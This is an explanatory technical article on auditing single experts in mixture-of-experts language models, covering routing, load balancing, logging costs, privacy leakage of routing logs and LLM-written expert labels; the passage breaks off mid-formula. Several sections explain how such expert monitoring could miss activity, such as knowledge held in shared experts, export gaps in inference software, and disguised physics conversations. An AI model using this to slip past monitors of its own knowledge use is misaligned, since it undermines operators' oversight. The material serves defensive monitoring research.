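# Auditing individual experts in mixture-of-experts language models

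## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what it means to audit one expert

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or part of a word). This lets developers make a model very large without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The design dates from the early 1990s, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks alongside a gating network that learned how much weight to give each one.

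An MoE model activates different parts, called experts, for different tokens, and whoever runs it can log which ones were active. Suppose that one expert held most of what the model knows about physics. Its activity would then show when the model was using that knowledge, and activity in an unrelated context, such as a cake recipe, would need an explanation. The main difficulty is determining whether real experts are specialized enough for this, which depends on how the layer works.

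### From a dense layer to a mixture of experts

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector between two layers is the token's hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier updates. This running sum is called the residual stream.

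In a dense transformer, the feed-forward network is a single block that every token passes through in full. The block projects the hidden state up to a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and then projects that list back down to the original length. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) write the whole step as $h = u + \mathrm{FFN}(u)$, where $u$ is the hidden state after attention.

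An MoE layer replaces the block with $N$ networks of the same construction, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and puts a router in front of them. A token then goes through these steps:

1. Its hidden state $x$ arrives from the attention part of the layer.
2. The router multiplies $x$ by a small matrix with one row per expert. The result is $N$ raw scores, the router logits.
3. The layer turns the logits into positive scores, often with a softmax (raise $e$ to the power of each logit, then divide by the total), and selects the $K$ experts with the highest scores.
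4. Each selected expert computes its output $E_i(x)$, a vector as long as $x$. The other experts do nothing for this token.
5. The layer multiplies each output by a routing weight $g_i(x)$, adds up the results, and adds the sum to the residual stream.

In one line, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

with $g_i(x) = 0$ for every expert outside the top $K$.

This example uses a layer with four experts, $K = 2$, and a hidden state shortened to two numbers, (3, 1). The logits and outputs below are invented.

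| Expert | Router logit | Softmax score | Routing weight | Output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (−2, 4) | (−0.54, 1.08) |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0 | none | none |

Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores. Rescaling those two scores so that they sum to one gives the routing weights 0.73 and 0.27. The weighted outputs add up to $y$ = (0.19, 1.08), and adding $y$ to the hidden state changes it from (3, 1) to (3.19, 2.08).

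Expert 3 has a much larger routing weight than expert 1, but expert 1 changes the token's vector more. Its weighted output has length 1.21, compared with 0.73 for expert 3. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) stress this difference between selection and effect in *The Expert Strikes Back*. Selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process the token, and the expert may still output a vector close to zero.

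Models calculate the weights differently. Dai and colleagues use the softmax scores without rescaling them, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24 in the example. The layer in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) scores each expert separately with a logistic function and then rescales the selected scores, as the table does. In every version, the router is very small relative to what it controls. It accounts for 0.018% of all parameters in the larger setting that *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) covers.

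### Shared experts and the pressure to spread tokens

Early MoE language models often had 8 or 16 experts per layer. Dai and colleagues argued that with so few experts, each one has to absorb very different kinds of knowledge, and several end up learning the same common material. To address the first problem, they split the experts into smaller ones and selected more of them, without increasing computation. Selecting two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and selecting eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion.

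To reduce duplication among experts, DeepSeek's design sets some aside as shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's output. These are meant to learn what all text needs, such as ordinary grammar, leaving the routed experts free to specialize. Shared experts are common but not universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that follows DeepSeek's design in most respects but omits them. Because a shared expert is always active, an auditor learns nothing from its activation, even though it may well hold some of the model's knowledge of physics.

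The routed experts are subject to a different pressure. An expert that receives more tokens early in training gets more updates, improves faster, and so attracts still more tokens, while its neighbours stay undertrained. Researchers call the end state routing collapse. Uneven use also costs time, because developers often place experts on different processors and the busiest one holds up the rest. Training therefore usually includes a load-balancing term. A common form is

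$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average score the router gives it. With four experts in perfectly even use, the term equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If two experts take everything in equal parts, it rises to 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2. Training pushes the term down and so spreads the tokens out.

Some recent models instead rely mainly on a bias for each expert, which training raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many. As the Muon paper describes, the layer adds this bias to the expert's score when it selects the top $K$ but leaves it out of the routing weights. An expert can therefore be selected partly because it was under-used, even if another expert fitted the token better.

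Load balancing works against a physics expert more strongly when it is computed over less text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that training software usually computes the load-balancing term on a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one processor handles at a time, and that these sequences often come from a single domain. Even if they are all code, the term pushes the router to spread them evenly over all experts. When Qiu and colleagues computed the term over the global batch of several hundred sequences, domain patterns appeared, and many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas no expert exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics under micro-batch balancing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same contrast between balancing each sequence and balancing each batch.

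Current practice is somewhere in between. DeepSeek-V4 uses biases plus a slight penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, on imbalance within single sequences. Beam uses a penalty five times as large. Whether a model has anything like a physics expert may therefore depend partly on how its training balances the load across experts.

### A separate set of experts in every layer

In a standard MoE model, every layer has its own router and its own experts, and these share no parameters across layers, so expert 40 of layer 12 and expert 40 of layer 13 have only their number in common. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one shared expert and 384 routed ones, of which six are active per token. Over 61 layers, that makes 23,424 routed experts and 366 selections for every token. "The physics expert" in such a model would usually be a set of layer-and-expert pairs that tend to be active on physics, rather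 than one component, and an auditor has to decide which pairs to include. An exception is an experimental design in *MoRE* (2026), which lets neighbouring layers use a common pool of experts, so a token can be routed to the same expert twice.

Some expert selections don't reflect the content of a text. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed hash function replaces the learned router and assigns experts by the token's identity, so the token "charge" goes to the same experts whether it comes from a physics paper or a phone bill.

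DeepSeek-AI also uses the word "expert" for whole models that it trains for mathematics, coding and other areas and then distils into a single model. These models do not correspond to particular experts inside a layer.

### Neurons and experts that respond to unrelated things

Neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described how this can work and called it superposition. The network stores concepts as nearly perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. Any one text involves few of the concepts, so two that share neurons seldom interfere with each other. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret because individual neurons become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

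MoE layers seem to ease this problem at the level of neurons. Herbst and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time in 12 models, and a single neuron was enough more often in an MoE expert than in a dense layer. OLMoE, an open MoE model with about 1 billion active parameters, did better on this test than the dense OLMo-7B. Part of the gap may exist because the procedure takes the best result over all layers and, in MoE models, over all experts too, which gives MoE models more chances to produce a neuron that can detect a concept on its own. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar result in toy networks trained on synthetic data, so it is unclear how far that result applies to large transformers.

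A whole expert can be polysemantic too, even if its neurons are fairly monosemantic. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They expect those topics to be unrelated, for two reasons. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere little when they share an expert, just as features that rarely occur together interfere little when they share neurons in superposition. Second, load balancing over small batches forces the router to spread tokens from the same domain across different experts.

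To test whether each expert covers a single domain, the study used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's selection and counted how many of about 50 topic clusters they fell into. An expert with a single domain would give one cluster, and chance would give about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. So the experts have some thematic coherence, but far less than a label like "physics" implies. One expert, for example, was active on both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices.

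### Two forms of physics expert

A model might come to have a physics expert in two ways. An emergent physics expert arises in ordinary training, without anyone assigning its role. A researcher runs physics texts through the finished model, notices that the router selects certain experts unusually often, and calls them physics experts. That name is a hypothesis about those experts, and whether it fits any experts in real models depends on the evidence on domains.

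An assigned physics expert is one whose subject is chosen before training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for nuclear physics to the feed-forward block of every layer, next to similar modules for virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is again a sum, $\sum_i m_i E_i(x)$, but $m_i$ is either 0 or 1. During training it depends mainly on the data's label, and in deployment the operator sets it. The model has no learned router and doesn't choose modules token by token, so strictly speaking it is a dense transformer with removable parts.

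This difference changes what "active" means. An emergent expert is active when the router selects it, but an assigned module of this kind processes every token once the operator has switched it on, whatever the text is about. An auditor therefore can't learn anything about the text from the fact that the module is on, and would have to look at the size or content of its output instead.

Roland and colleagues built their modules to address a dilemma about dual-use knowledge. Some of the knowledge that helps make a vaccine also helps make a biological weapon. A developer who gives every user the same model must either withhold that knowledge from everyone or provide it to everyone. If the knowledge sits in one module, the developer can remove that module for most users and keep it for those with a legitimate need. The method is designed for removal, but a natural further use would be to monitor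 the module while a trusted user has access to it.

There are also practical reasons to audit experts. Herbst and colleagues suggest that readable experts could make large models easier to debug, although the same knowledge could help an attacker find the components to tamper with. The DeepSeek-V3 report says that a shift in the domain of incoming text could load experts unevenly during use and reduce efficiency. For example, a sudden run of physics questions could overload the processors that hold the experts handling them.

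### Auditing and unexpected activity

Auditing an expert consists of three tasks. Recording means storing, for each token, whether the expert was selected, its routing weight, and how much it added to the residual stream. Interpreting means writing a description of the expert that can be tested and found wrong. Flagging means comparing new activity with what is expected from the description and earlier records, and passing on the mismatches. Errors in earlier tasks affect later ones, since a wrong description causes normal activity to be flagged. Herbst and colleagues advise treating these descriptions as tentative summaries and never as the only guarantee of safety.

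The simplest kind of unexpected activity for a physics expert is activity on text that is not about physics. Much of this will be harmless. Each token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro goes to 6 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, so an expert that receives an equal share of tokens processes about 1.6% of them. Suppose that physics makes up 0.1% of the traffic. Even if every physics token went to this expert, about 94% of the tokens it processed would be about something else, so flagging every such token would be useless. It is more informative to look for text on which the expert is active well above its base rate (how often it is active over all text), for example because the text is a disguised conversation about physics.

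The expert may also be inactive on physics text. The layer selects only the $K$ highest-scoring experts, so an expert can score higher than usual and still not be selected. In the worked example, the logit of expert 4 could rise from 0 to 0.9 and the layer would still select experts 3 and 1. Physics text also contains many commas and articles, which don't require knowledge of physics. More worryingly, the model may be answering from knowledge held in a shared expert or in other layers, which monitoring only the named expert would miss.

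Finally, the expert may be active as usual but compute something different. A log of selections would not show this. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contribution. The top neurons overlapped by 58–74% for two samples from the same domain but by only 15–24% for samples from different domains, and experts typically held neurons for several domains. The same expert can therefore be active for both a physics text and a legal text while largely different neurons within it contribute the most.

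An expert's computation can also change between versions of a model. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints, the saved states of a model in training, and picked out transitions in which at most 5% of the routing load had moved but the ranking of neurons had clearly shifted, with a correlation below 0.90. On fresh texts, 209 of the 240 transitions in OLMoE met both conditions again, as did 22 of 27 in another open model, OpenMoE. These changes occurred during pre-training, the long first phase on general text. In later phases the rankings mostly changed little, except in the first round of fine-tuning on example answers, where the median correlation was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for a third model, Instella. A developer who has described a physics expert in a base model would therefore have reason to recheck the description after that round, even if the routing logs look the same.

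## Recording what an expert does

While an MoE layer processes a token, software can record six kinds of data about its experts: which ones the router selected, their routing weights, the router logits of all experts, and each selected expert's contribution size, neuron activations, and output vector. An operator could store the selections for every token. Output vectors take about 4,000 times as much space, so an operator can store them only for small samples.

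### Selections and routing weights

The smallest general record is a list of the selected experts' ID numbers for each token and layer. This list can be used to count how often an expert is active on physics compared with other text, and it captures most of what matters in the router's decision. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on a model with eight active experts per token. Keeping the selected experts but discarding their routing weights raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 49.7%, while choosing the experts at random raised it by 1,667%.

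Selection alone is still misleading, because a selected expert may contribute almost nothing or, in some designs, nothing at all. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) covers routers that can give an expert a score of exactly zero. The layer selects $K$ experts regardless, sometimes including one whose routing weight is zero. The study therefore counts each expert's load twice, once over all selections and once over only those with a positive weight.

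The selected experts can also change while the layer's output stays nearly the same. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined cases where merging models changed which experts the router selected. The dropped experts and their replacements had almost unrelated outputs. Even the most similar pair had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the layer's combined output kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.90 to 0.98. Experts common to both selections explain only part of this similarity, since random replacements with the same overlap scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. If an expert usually selected for physics text disappears from the log, the model may still be handling that text much as before.

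Routing weights distinguish a dominant expert from one that barely reached the top $K$. In models that rescale the selected scores to sum to one, an expert's weight also depends on the scores of the other selected experts. A score of 0.24 becomes a weight of 0.27 if the other selected expert scored 0.64, but 0.5 if it also scored 0.24. The weight also doesn't measure the size of the output vector it multiplies.

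### Router logits

The logits cover every expert in the layer, so they show when an expert comes close to being selected, such as a physics expert whose score rises without reaching the top $K$. The raw values need a reference point, because adding the same number to all logits in a layer changes neither the softmax scores nor the selection. One natural reference is the $K$-th highest logit, the threshold for selection. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from such a threshold in REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts. On general text, training adds a penalty if the highest logit among the new experts comes too close to the threshold set by the original ones.

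In models that add a load-balancing bias during selection, the logits alone don't determine which experts the router picks. An auditor of such a model also needs the biases, but only one copy per model version.

Logits also show how much higher the router scores its top expert than the others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, averaged each token's highest softmax score across a text and found that the average fell when they shuffled or reversed the tokens. A low average may therefore be a sign of unusual input, but it doesn't show what is unusual about it. The router computes its logits before any expert runs, so they contain no information about what an expert does with the token.

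### The size of an expert's contribution

The contribution norm fills this gap:

$$c_i(x) = g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. It is the length of what expert $i$ adds to the residual stream for token $x$. Herbst and colleagues use it to find the texts on which an expert is really active, since it is small whenever either the routing weight or the output is small. It also works for shared experts, since the size of their contribution can vary with the text.

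The norm discards direction, so adding norms overstates the combined output when contributions partly cancel. In the worked example of the four-expert layer, the two weighted outputs have lengths of 1.21 and 0.73. These lengths add up to 1.94, but the vector sum of the outputs has a length of 1.10.

A large contribution may also have little effect on the model's prediction. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested how well routing statistics predict an expert's importance in three MoE models. At 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, switched off the highest-ranked one and then the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much each ablation worsened next-token prediction. They tried four statistics averaged over a corpus: usage rate, mean routing weight, and the size and spread of activations. None reliably predicted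 importance in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The routing weight at the token itself predicted importance only in the last layer of OLMoE, and weakly.

Redundancy explains much of this. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from a single layer, the average loss barely changed in the layers they tested from the first to the tenth. In the last layer, removing two did clear damage. Ranking experts by their contribution norm at the token itself might predict importance better, but they did not try it. Until someone does, an auditor who sees a large norm still needs an ablation to establish that the expert mattered.

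Norms from different layers aren't directly comparable either. In OLMoE, the average contribution of a single expert grew from 0.0041 in the first layer to 0.1697 in the last. A contribution of 0.1 would be about 24 times the average in the first layer but ordinary in the last, so each expert needs a baseline from its own layer.

### Neurons and output vectors

A record of neuron activations shows which parts of an expert a text uses. For neuron $j$ inside expert $i$, Zhou and colleagues measure a contribution of length

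$$g_i(x)\,|a_j(x)|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that the activation multiplies to become output. A strongly active neuron with a short output vector does little. To score a neuron over a whole text, they square these lengths, add them up over the tokens and take the square root.

These scores reflect the form of a text as well as its subject. For material in the same category, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and free-form generation tasks overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. An auditor who takes a baseline from multiple-choice physics questions should therefore expect somewhat different neurons in an ordinary conversation about physics. Herbst and colleagues also warn against adding up neuron activations to measure a whole expert, because the sum doesn't reflect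 the expert's final output.

The output vector is the most complete record of what one expert does. It shows the size and direction of the expert's contribution, but not how later layers use it. An auditor can compare the vector with the outputs of other experts or check which next words it makes more likely.

### What the records cost to store

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 40 MoE layers, each with one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which are active per token. Each token therefore produces 40 × 8 = 320 selections. An expert's number fits in one byte, which can hold 256 values, and a 16-bit routing weight takes two more, so recording the selections takes 960 bytes per token. Each expert has 512 neurons, and its output vector contains 2,048 numbers.

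The table uses two bytes for every value except expert numbers. It leaves out the shared expert and any compression.

| Record | Bytes per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Routing mass of one watched group, per layer | 80 | 80 GB |
| Selected experts | 320 | 320 GB |
| Selected experts and routing weights | 960 | 960 GB |
| The same, plus contribution norms | 1,600 | 1.6 TB |
| All router logits | 20,480 | 20.5 TB |
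| Input vector of every MoE layer | 163,840 | 164 TB |
| Neuron activations in selected experts | 327,680 | 328 TB |
| Output vectors of selected experts | 1,310,720 | 1.31 PB |

Contribution norms take much less space than the logits because only the selected experts have one. But they are harder to obtain, because the software has to measure each expert's output before the layer sums them.

An auditor who already knows which group of experts to watch can keep the smallest record. In each layer, it is the sum of the routing weights of the selected experts in that group. Jin and colleagues compute this sum for each token and layer when they train REX, which they tested on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B among other models. A value near zero doesn't always mean that the group was inactive, since an expert can enter the top $K$ with a very small weight. The auditor also can't use this record to examine an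 expert outside the group later.

Storing the input vector of each layer takes an eighth as much space as storing the output vectors. Anyone with the model's parameters can recompute the logits, neuron activations and outputs from the input vector. Keeping the text and running the same version of the model on it again takes even less space, about four bytes per token. The second run may differ slightly. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) note in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that near-ties between experts and small numerical differences on the processors occasionally change a selection. Rerunning also comes too late for live monitoring. An operator could keep a small record for all traffic and rerun only the texts that need a closer look.

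### From tokens to whole texts

To compare texts of different lengths, Wang and colleagues summarize each one as a usage-frequency vector. Each layer has its own vector, with one entry per expert:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{t,i},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $m_{t,i}$ is 1 if the router selected expert $i$ for token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a layer with four experts and $K = 2$ selects experts 1 and 3 for the first two tokens of a text and experts 3 and 4 for the third. The counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, and dividing by six gives (0.33, 0, 0.50, 0.17).

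This average doesn't show when the expert was active. Suppose a physics expert is normally active on 3% of tokens, and a 10,000-token text contains a 40-token passage on which it is active every time. The expert is then active on about 339 tokens instead of 300, or 3.4%. Ordinary differences between texts could easily produce a rise of that size. Within the passage, the rate is 100%, so counting over short overlapping windows would make the burst obvious.

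Another option is to keep the highest value in the text. Herbst and colleagues score a sequence by its largest contribution norm at any token, so a brief burst can raise the score. A single odd token can also raise it, and longer texts are more likely to contain one, so it makes sense to store both the maximum and the average.

Averaging the contribution norm over all tokens can also hide an expert that is rarely active but contributes a lot when it is. An expert active on 1% of tokens with a norm of 10 and another active on 50% of tokens with a norm of 0.2 both average 0.1. *REAP the Experts* (2025), which describes a method for removing dispensable experts, averages only over the tokens on which an expert is active, which gives 10 and 0.2 in this example.

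### Separate records for prompts and answers

A model processes the prompt before it generates an answer token by token, and averaging an expert's activity over both can hide its activity during the answer. If a user pastes in 1,900 tokens of recipes and gets a 100-token answer about reactor physics, the answer makes up only 5% of the average. Activity during the answer is also better evidence of the knowledge the model is drawing on, because activity on the prompt is a response to text that someone else supplied. Prompt activity can't substitute for answer activity, since Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt doesn't reliably predict routing during generation.

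In a conversation with several turns, each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers. A log should therefore also record who wrote each token, so that an auditor doesn't mistake text about physics that the model wrote for text from the user.

### What inference software can export

Two open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, can already record which experts are selected. According to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, vLLM can return the indices of the selected experts with each response, in separate arrays for the prompt and the generated text. Its developers built this for reinforcement learning, where the training step has to reproduce the routing used during generation. The feature lowered throughput by about 2% in their test. It uses two bytes per expert index, which would come to 640 bytes per token for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It doesn't export routing weights,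 logits or expert outputs.

The export has gaps, and software that treats them as inactivity will underestimate how often an expert was active. When vLLM reuses stored computation for the opening of a prompt, it marks those positions with −1. When it interrupts a request and resumes it later, it drops the routing record without any other warning. vLLM also exports the data only after a request finishes, so a monitor can't use it to stop an answer halfway.

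SGLang records expert use mainly to spread busy experts over more processors. NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* lists four recording modes. The most detailed mode stores the selections for every token and slows the system most. The others store counts for each pass through the model, exact counts over several passes, or approximate counts with less overhead. One pass can process several users' requests together, so an auditor can't tell from these counts which conversation activated a physics expert. SGLang also has commands to start, stop and save a recording on a running server.

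### Routing logs as a privacy risk

A list of the experts selected for each token reveals much of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages of web text using only the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b. When they decoded each token from its own selections, without those of the surrounding tokens, they recovered 63.1%. Random errors in the log reduced the accuracy, but some of the text could still be recovered. They had the selections from all 24 layers, and did not measure how well the method works on much longer passages, on partial logs or across model families.

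Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should handle per-token selections as they do the text itself. Both would then have the same access limits and retention period. If a user deletes a conversation, the operator should delete its routing log too. An outside auditor who receives only routing logs should follow the same rules as one who receives the conversations.

Totals and averages also leak information about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports that, in an MoE model for DNA sequences, the number of tokens each expert received in a 1,024-token window identified which of 16 groups of organisms the source genome belonged to 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

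Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, found that routing logs also put private training data at risk, because they help reveal whether a given document was used to fine-tune a model. The researchers added the document's average routing scores to a method that already used the model's outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the share of training documents they identified by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across nine combinations of model and data. Using selection counts instead of scores gave similar gains. In one combination, adding noise to the log cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6, but the noisy values had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true ones, which would also make them less useful for an audit.

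Some researchers see routing data as a way to protect privacy. *RouteScan* (2026) describes a system that rates a request's risk from aggregated expert loads measured while the model processes the prompt, so the auditor does not need to read the prompt or the answer. But the results on DNA and fine-tuning data show that aggregated loads can still carry sensitive information.

Smaller records seem to leak less. When Tan and colleagues kept only the load of the busiest expert, the gain in the same setting fell from 8.4 points to 1.75. None of these studies tested a single routing mass per layer for a watched group, so an operator should restrict access to that record too. The operator can probably keep it safely for longer than the full list of selections.

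## Describing in words what an expert does

A routing log shows when an expert was active, but an auditor also needs to know what the expert does. For example, expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE contributes most inside formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which every opening brace needs a closing one. Its output mainly makes closing braces more likely. Herbst and colleagues therefore label it as an expert that closes LaTeX mathematical environments.

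They used a language model to write that label. It wrote and tested labels for all 1,088 routed experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

### From strong activity to a label

For each expert, the pipeline has five steps:

1. The software takes one random 32-token sequence from each document in a large collection of web pages, papers and code, until it has processed two million tokens. That makes about 62,500 sequences.
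2. It scores each sequence by the expert's largest contribution norm at any token and keeps the top 40.
3. It picks 20 of the 40 at random. In each, it lists up to five tokens with the largest contributions and, for each of these, the three next tokens that the expert's output promotes most.
4. A language model, the explainer, reads this material and writes one sentence of 3 to 12 words about the expert's role.
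5. Another language model, the scorer, reads the label and 20 new sequences with some tokens highlighted. Ten come from the expert's own top 40, and ten come from the top 40 of other experts in the same layer. The scorer decides whether the highlighted tokens in each sequence fit the label.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview filled both roles. The result is an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of accepted sequences that belong to the expert and recall $R$ is the share of the expert's sequences that the scorer accepts. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9.

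When labels failed, the explainer had usually generalized from a few striking examples. It labeled expert 10 in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of achievement, based on words such as "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert was just as active before ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise". Using this label, the scorer accepted only one of the ten true examples and no false ones, so precision was 1.0, recall was 0.1, and F1 was 0.18.

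The label for expert 5 in layer 11 described it as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 sequences contained "i.e.". The label left out that the expert also helps to complete file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle". Two of the three sequences that Herbst and colleagues print for this expert come from physics texts, one on nuclear matter and one on photons, so a reader who looked only at their subject might mistake it for a physics expert.

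### Reading an expert's output as words

The third step of the pipeline turns an output vector into words with the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Every language model has an unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. At the end of the model, this matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector $v$ from an earlier point, such as the output of one expert:

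$$\ell = v\,W_U.$$

In the worked example of the four-expert layer, the weighted outputs of experts 1 and 3 were (−0.54, 1.08) and (0.73, 0). Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with these invented vectors:

| Token | Vector in $W_U$ | Score from expert 1 | Score from expert 3 | Score from the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutron | (2, 0) | −1.08 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| butter | (−1, 1) | 1.62 | −0.73 | 0.89 |
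| the | (0, 1) | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |

Expert 3 promotes "neutron", but the layer promotes "the" because expert 1 suppresses "neutron". A list of the tokens an expert promotes therefore describes only that expert's contribution, which may differ from what the model predicts.

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, whose outputs are mainly used by later layers. It can also mislead the explainer in other layers. Expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B promoted almost only Chinese tokens. Herbst and colleagues suspect this contributed to the expert's poor label, which had an F1 of 0.30.

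Direct logit attribution extends the logit lens to measure how much a vector pushes the model toward one chosen token $t$:

$$A_{v \to t} = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^{\top}\, W_U[:,t].$$

The term $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is needed because a model rescales its final hidden state before applying $W_U$. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the components' contributions aren't additive. Direct logit attribution treats the rescaling as a fixed linear map, which makes the contributions approximately additive. A researcher can then rank the experts in a layer by how much each one raised a given word's logit.

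### Predicting activity from a label

Herbst and colleagues used this ranking to check whether their labels make correct predictions about new text. They chose ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 test cases per expert from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In a sentence about "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

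In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer for the target word. It contributed almost nothing on control prompts, which Gemini had written for other experts, and the router did not select it on about 80% of them.

Both results are weaker than they look. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert with a positive attribution is automatically in the top eight. An average expert goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens, so 80% on control prompts is roughly what chance would give. The evidence for the labels is the contrast with the matched prompts, where the router consistently selected the labelled expert. This shows that the labels can predict some of an expert's activity on new text. The test can't reveal an expert's other uses, because the matched prompts cover only the use described in the label.

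### Four kinds of role

Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four kinds of role. Layer and expert numbers in the table start at zero.

| Role | Example | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical word endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Word fragments that build rare chemical terms |
| Syntactic | ERNIE-4.5 layer 15, expert 0 | Conjunctions such as "and" and "or" | Likely continuations, such as "like" |
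| Semantic | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX formulas | Closing braces |

The semantic experts come closest to the idea of a physics expert, and Herbst and colleagues find them mostly in middle and late layers. A few experts are very narrow. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and one in OLMoE responds to the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks and don't cover whole domains. A separate score of how specialized each expert is also supports this conclusion.

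The role-playing expert shows why a label needs more than a list of selected tokens. The router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where a specialist term is likely to follow, and its output promotes terms such as "spell" and "raid". From a log of selected tokens alone, it would look like an expert on conjunctions and prepositions.

A label can also score well but be wrong about what activates the expert. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", has an F1 of 0.88. On closer study, Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy", "az" and "uru", which are common in such names. One of its strongest examples is about GuruFocus.com, an investor website whose name contains "uru".

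### Experts with several unrelated uses

Lasy and colleagues, who presented RouterInterp at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, conclude instead that each expert handles several unrelated topics. They call this the superposed specialization hypothesis. If they are right, a label with a single theme would be incomplete for most experts.

Their method explains why the router selects an expert, and not what the expert's output does. It starts with the features of an SAE trained on the residual stream just before the layer. For each expert $i$, it computes the margin

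$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x),$$

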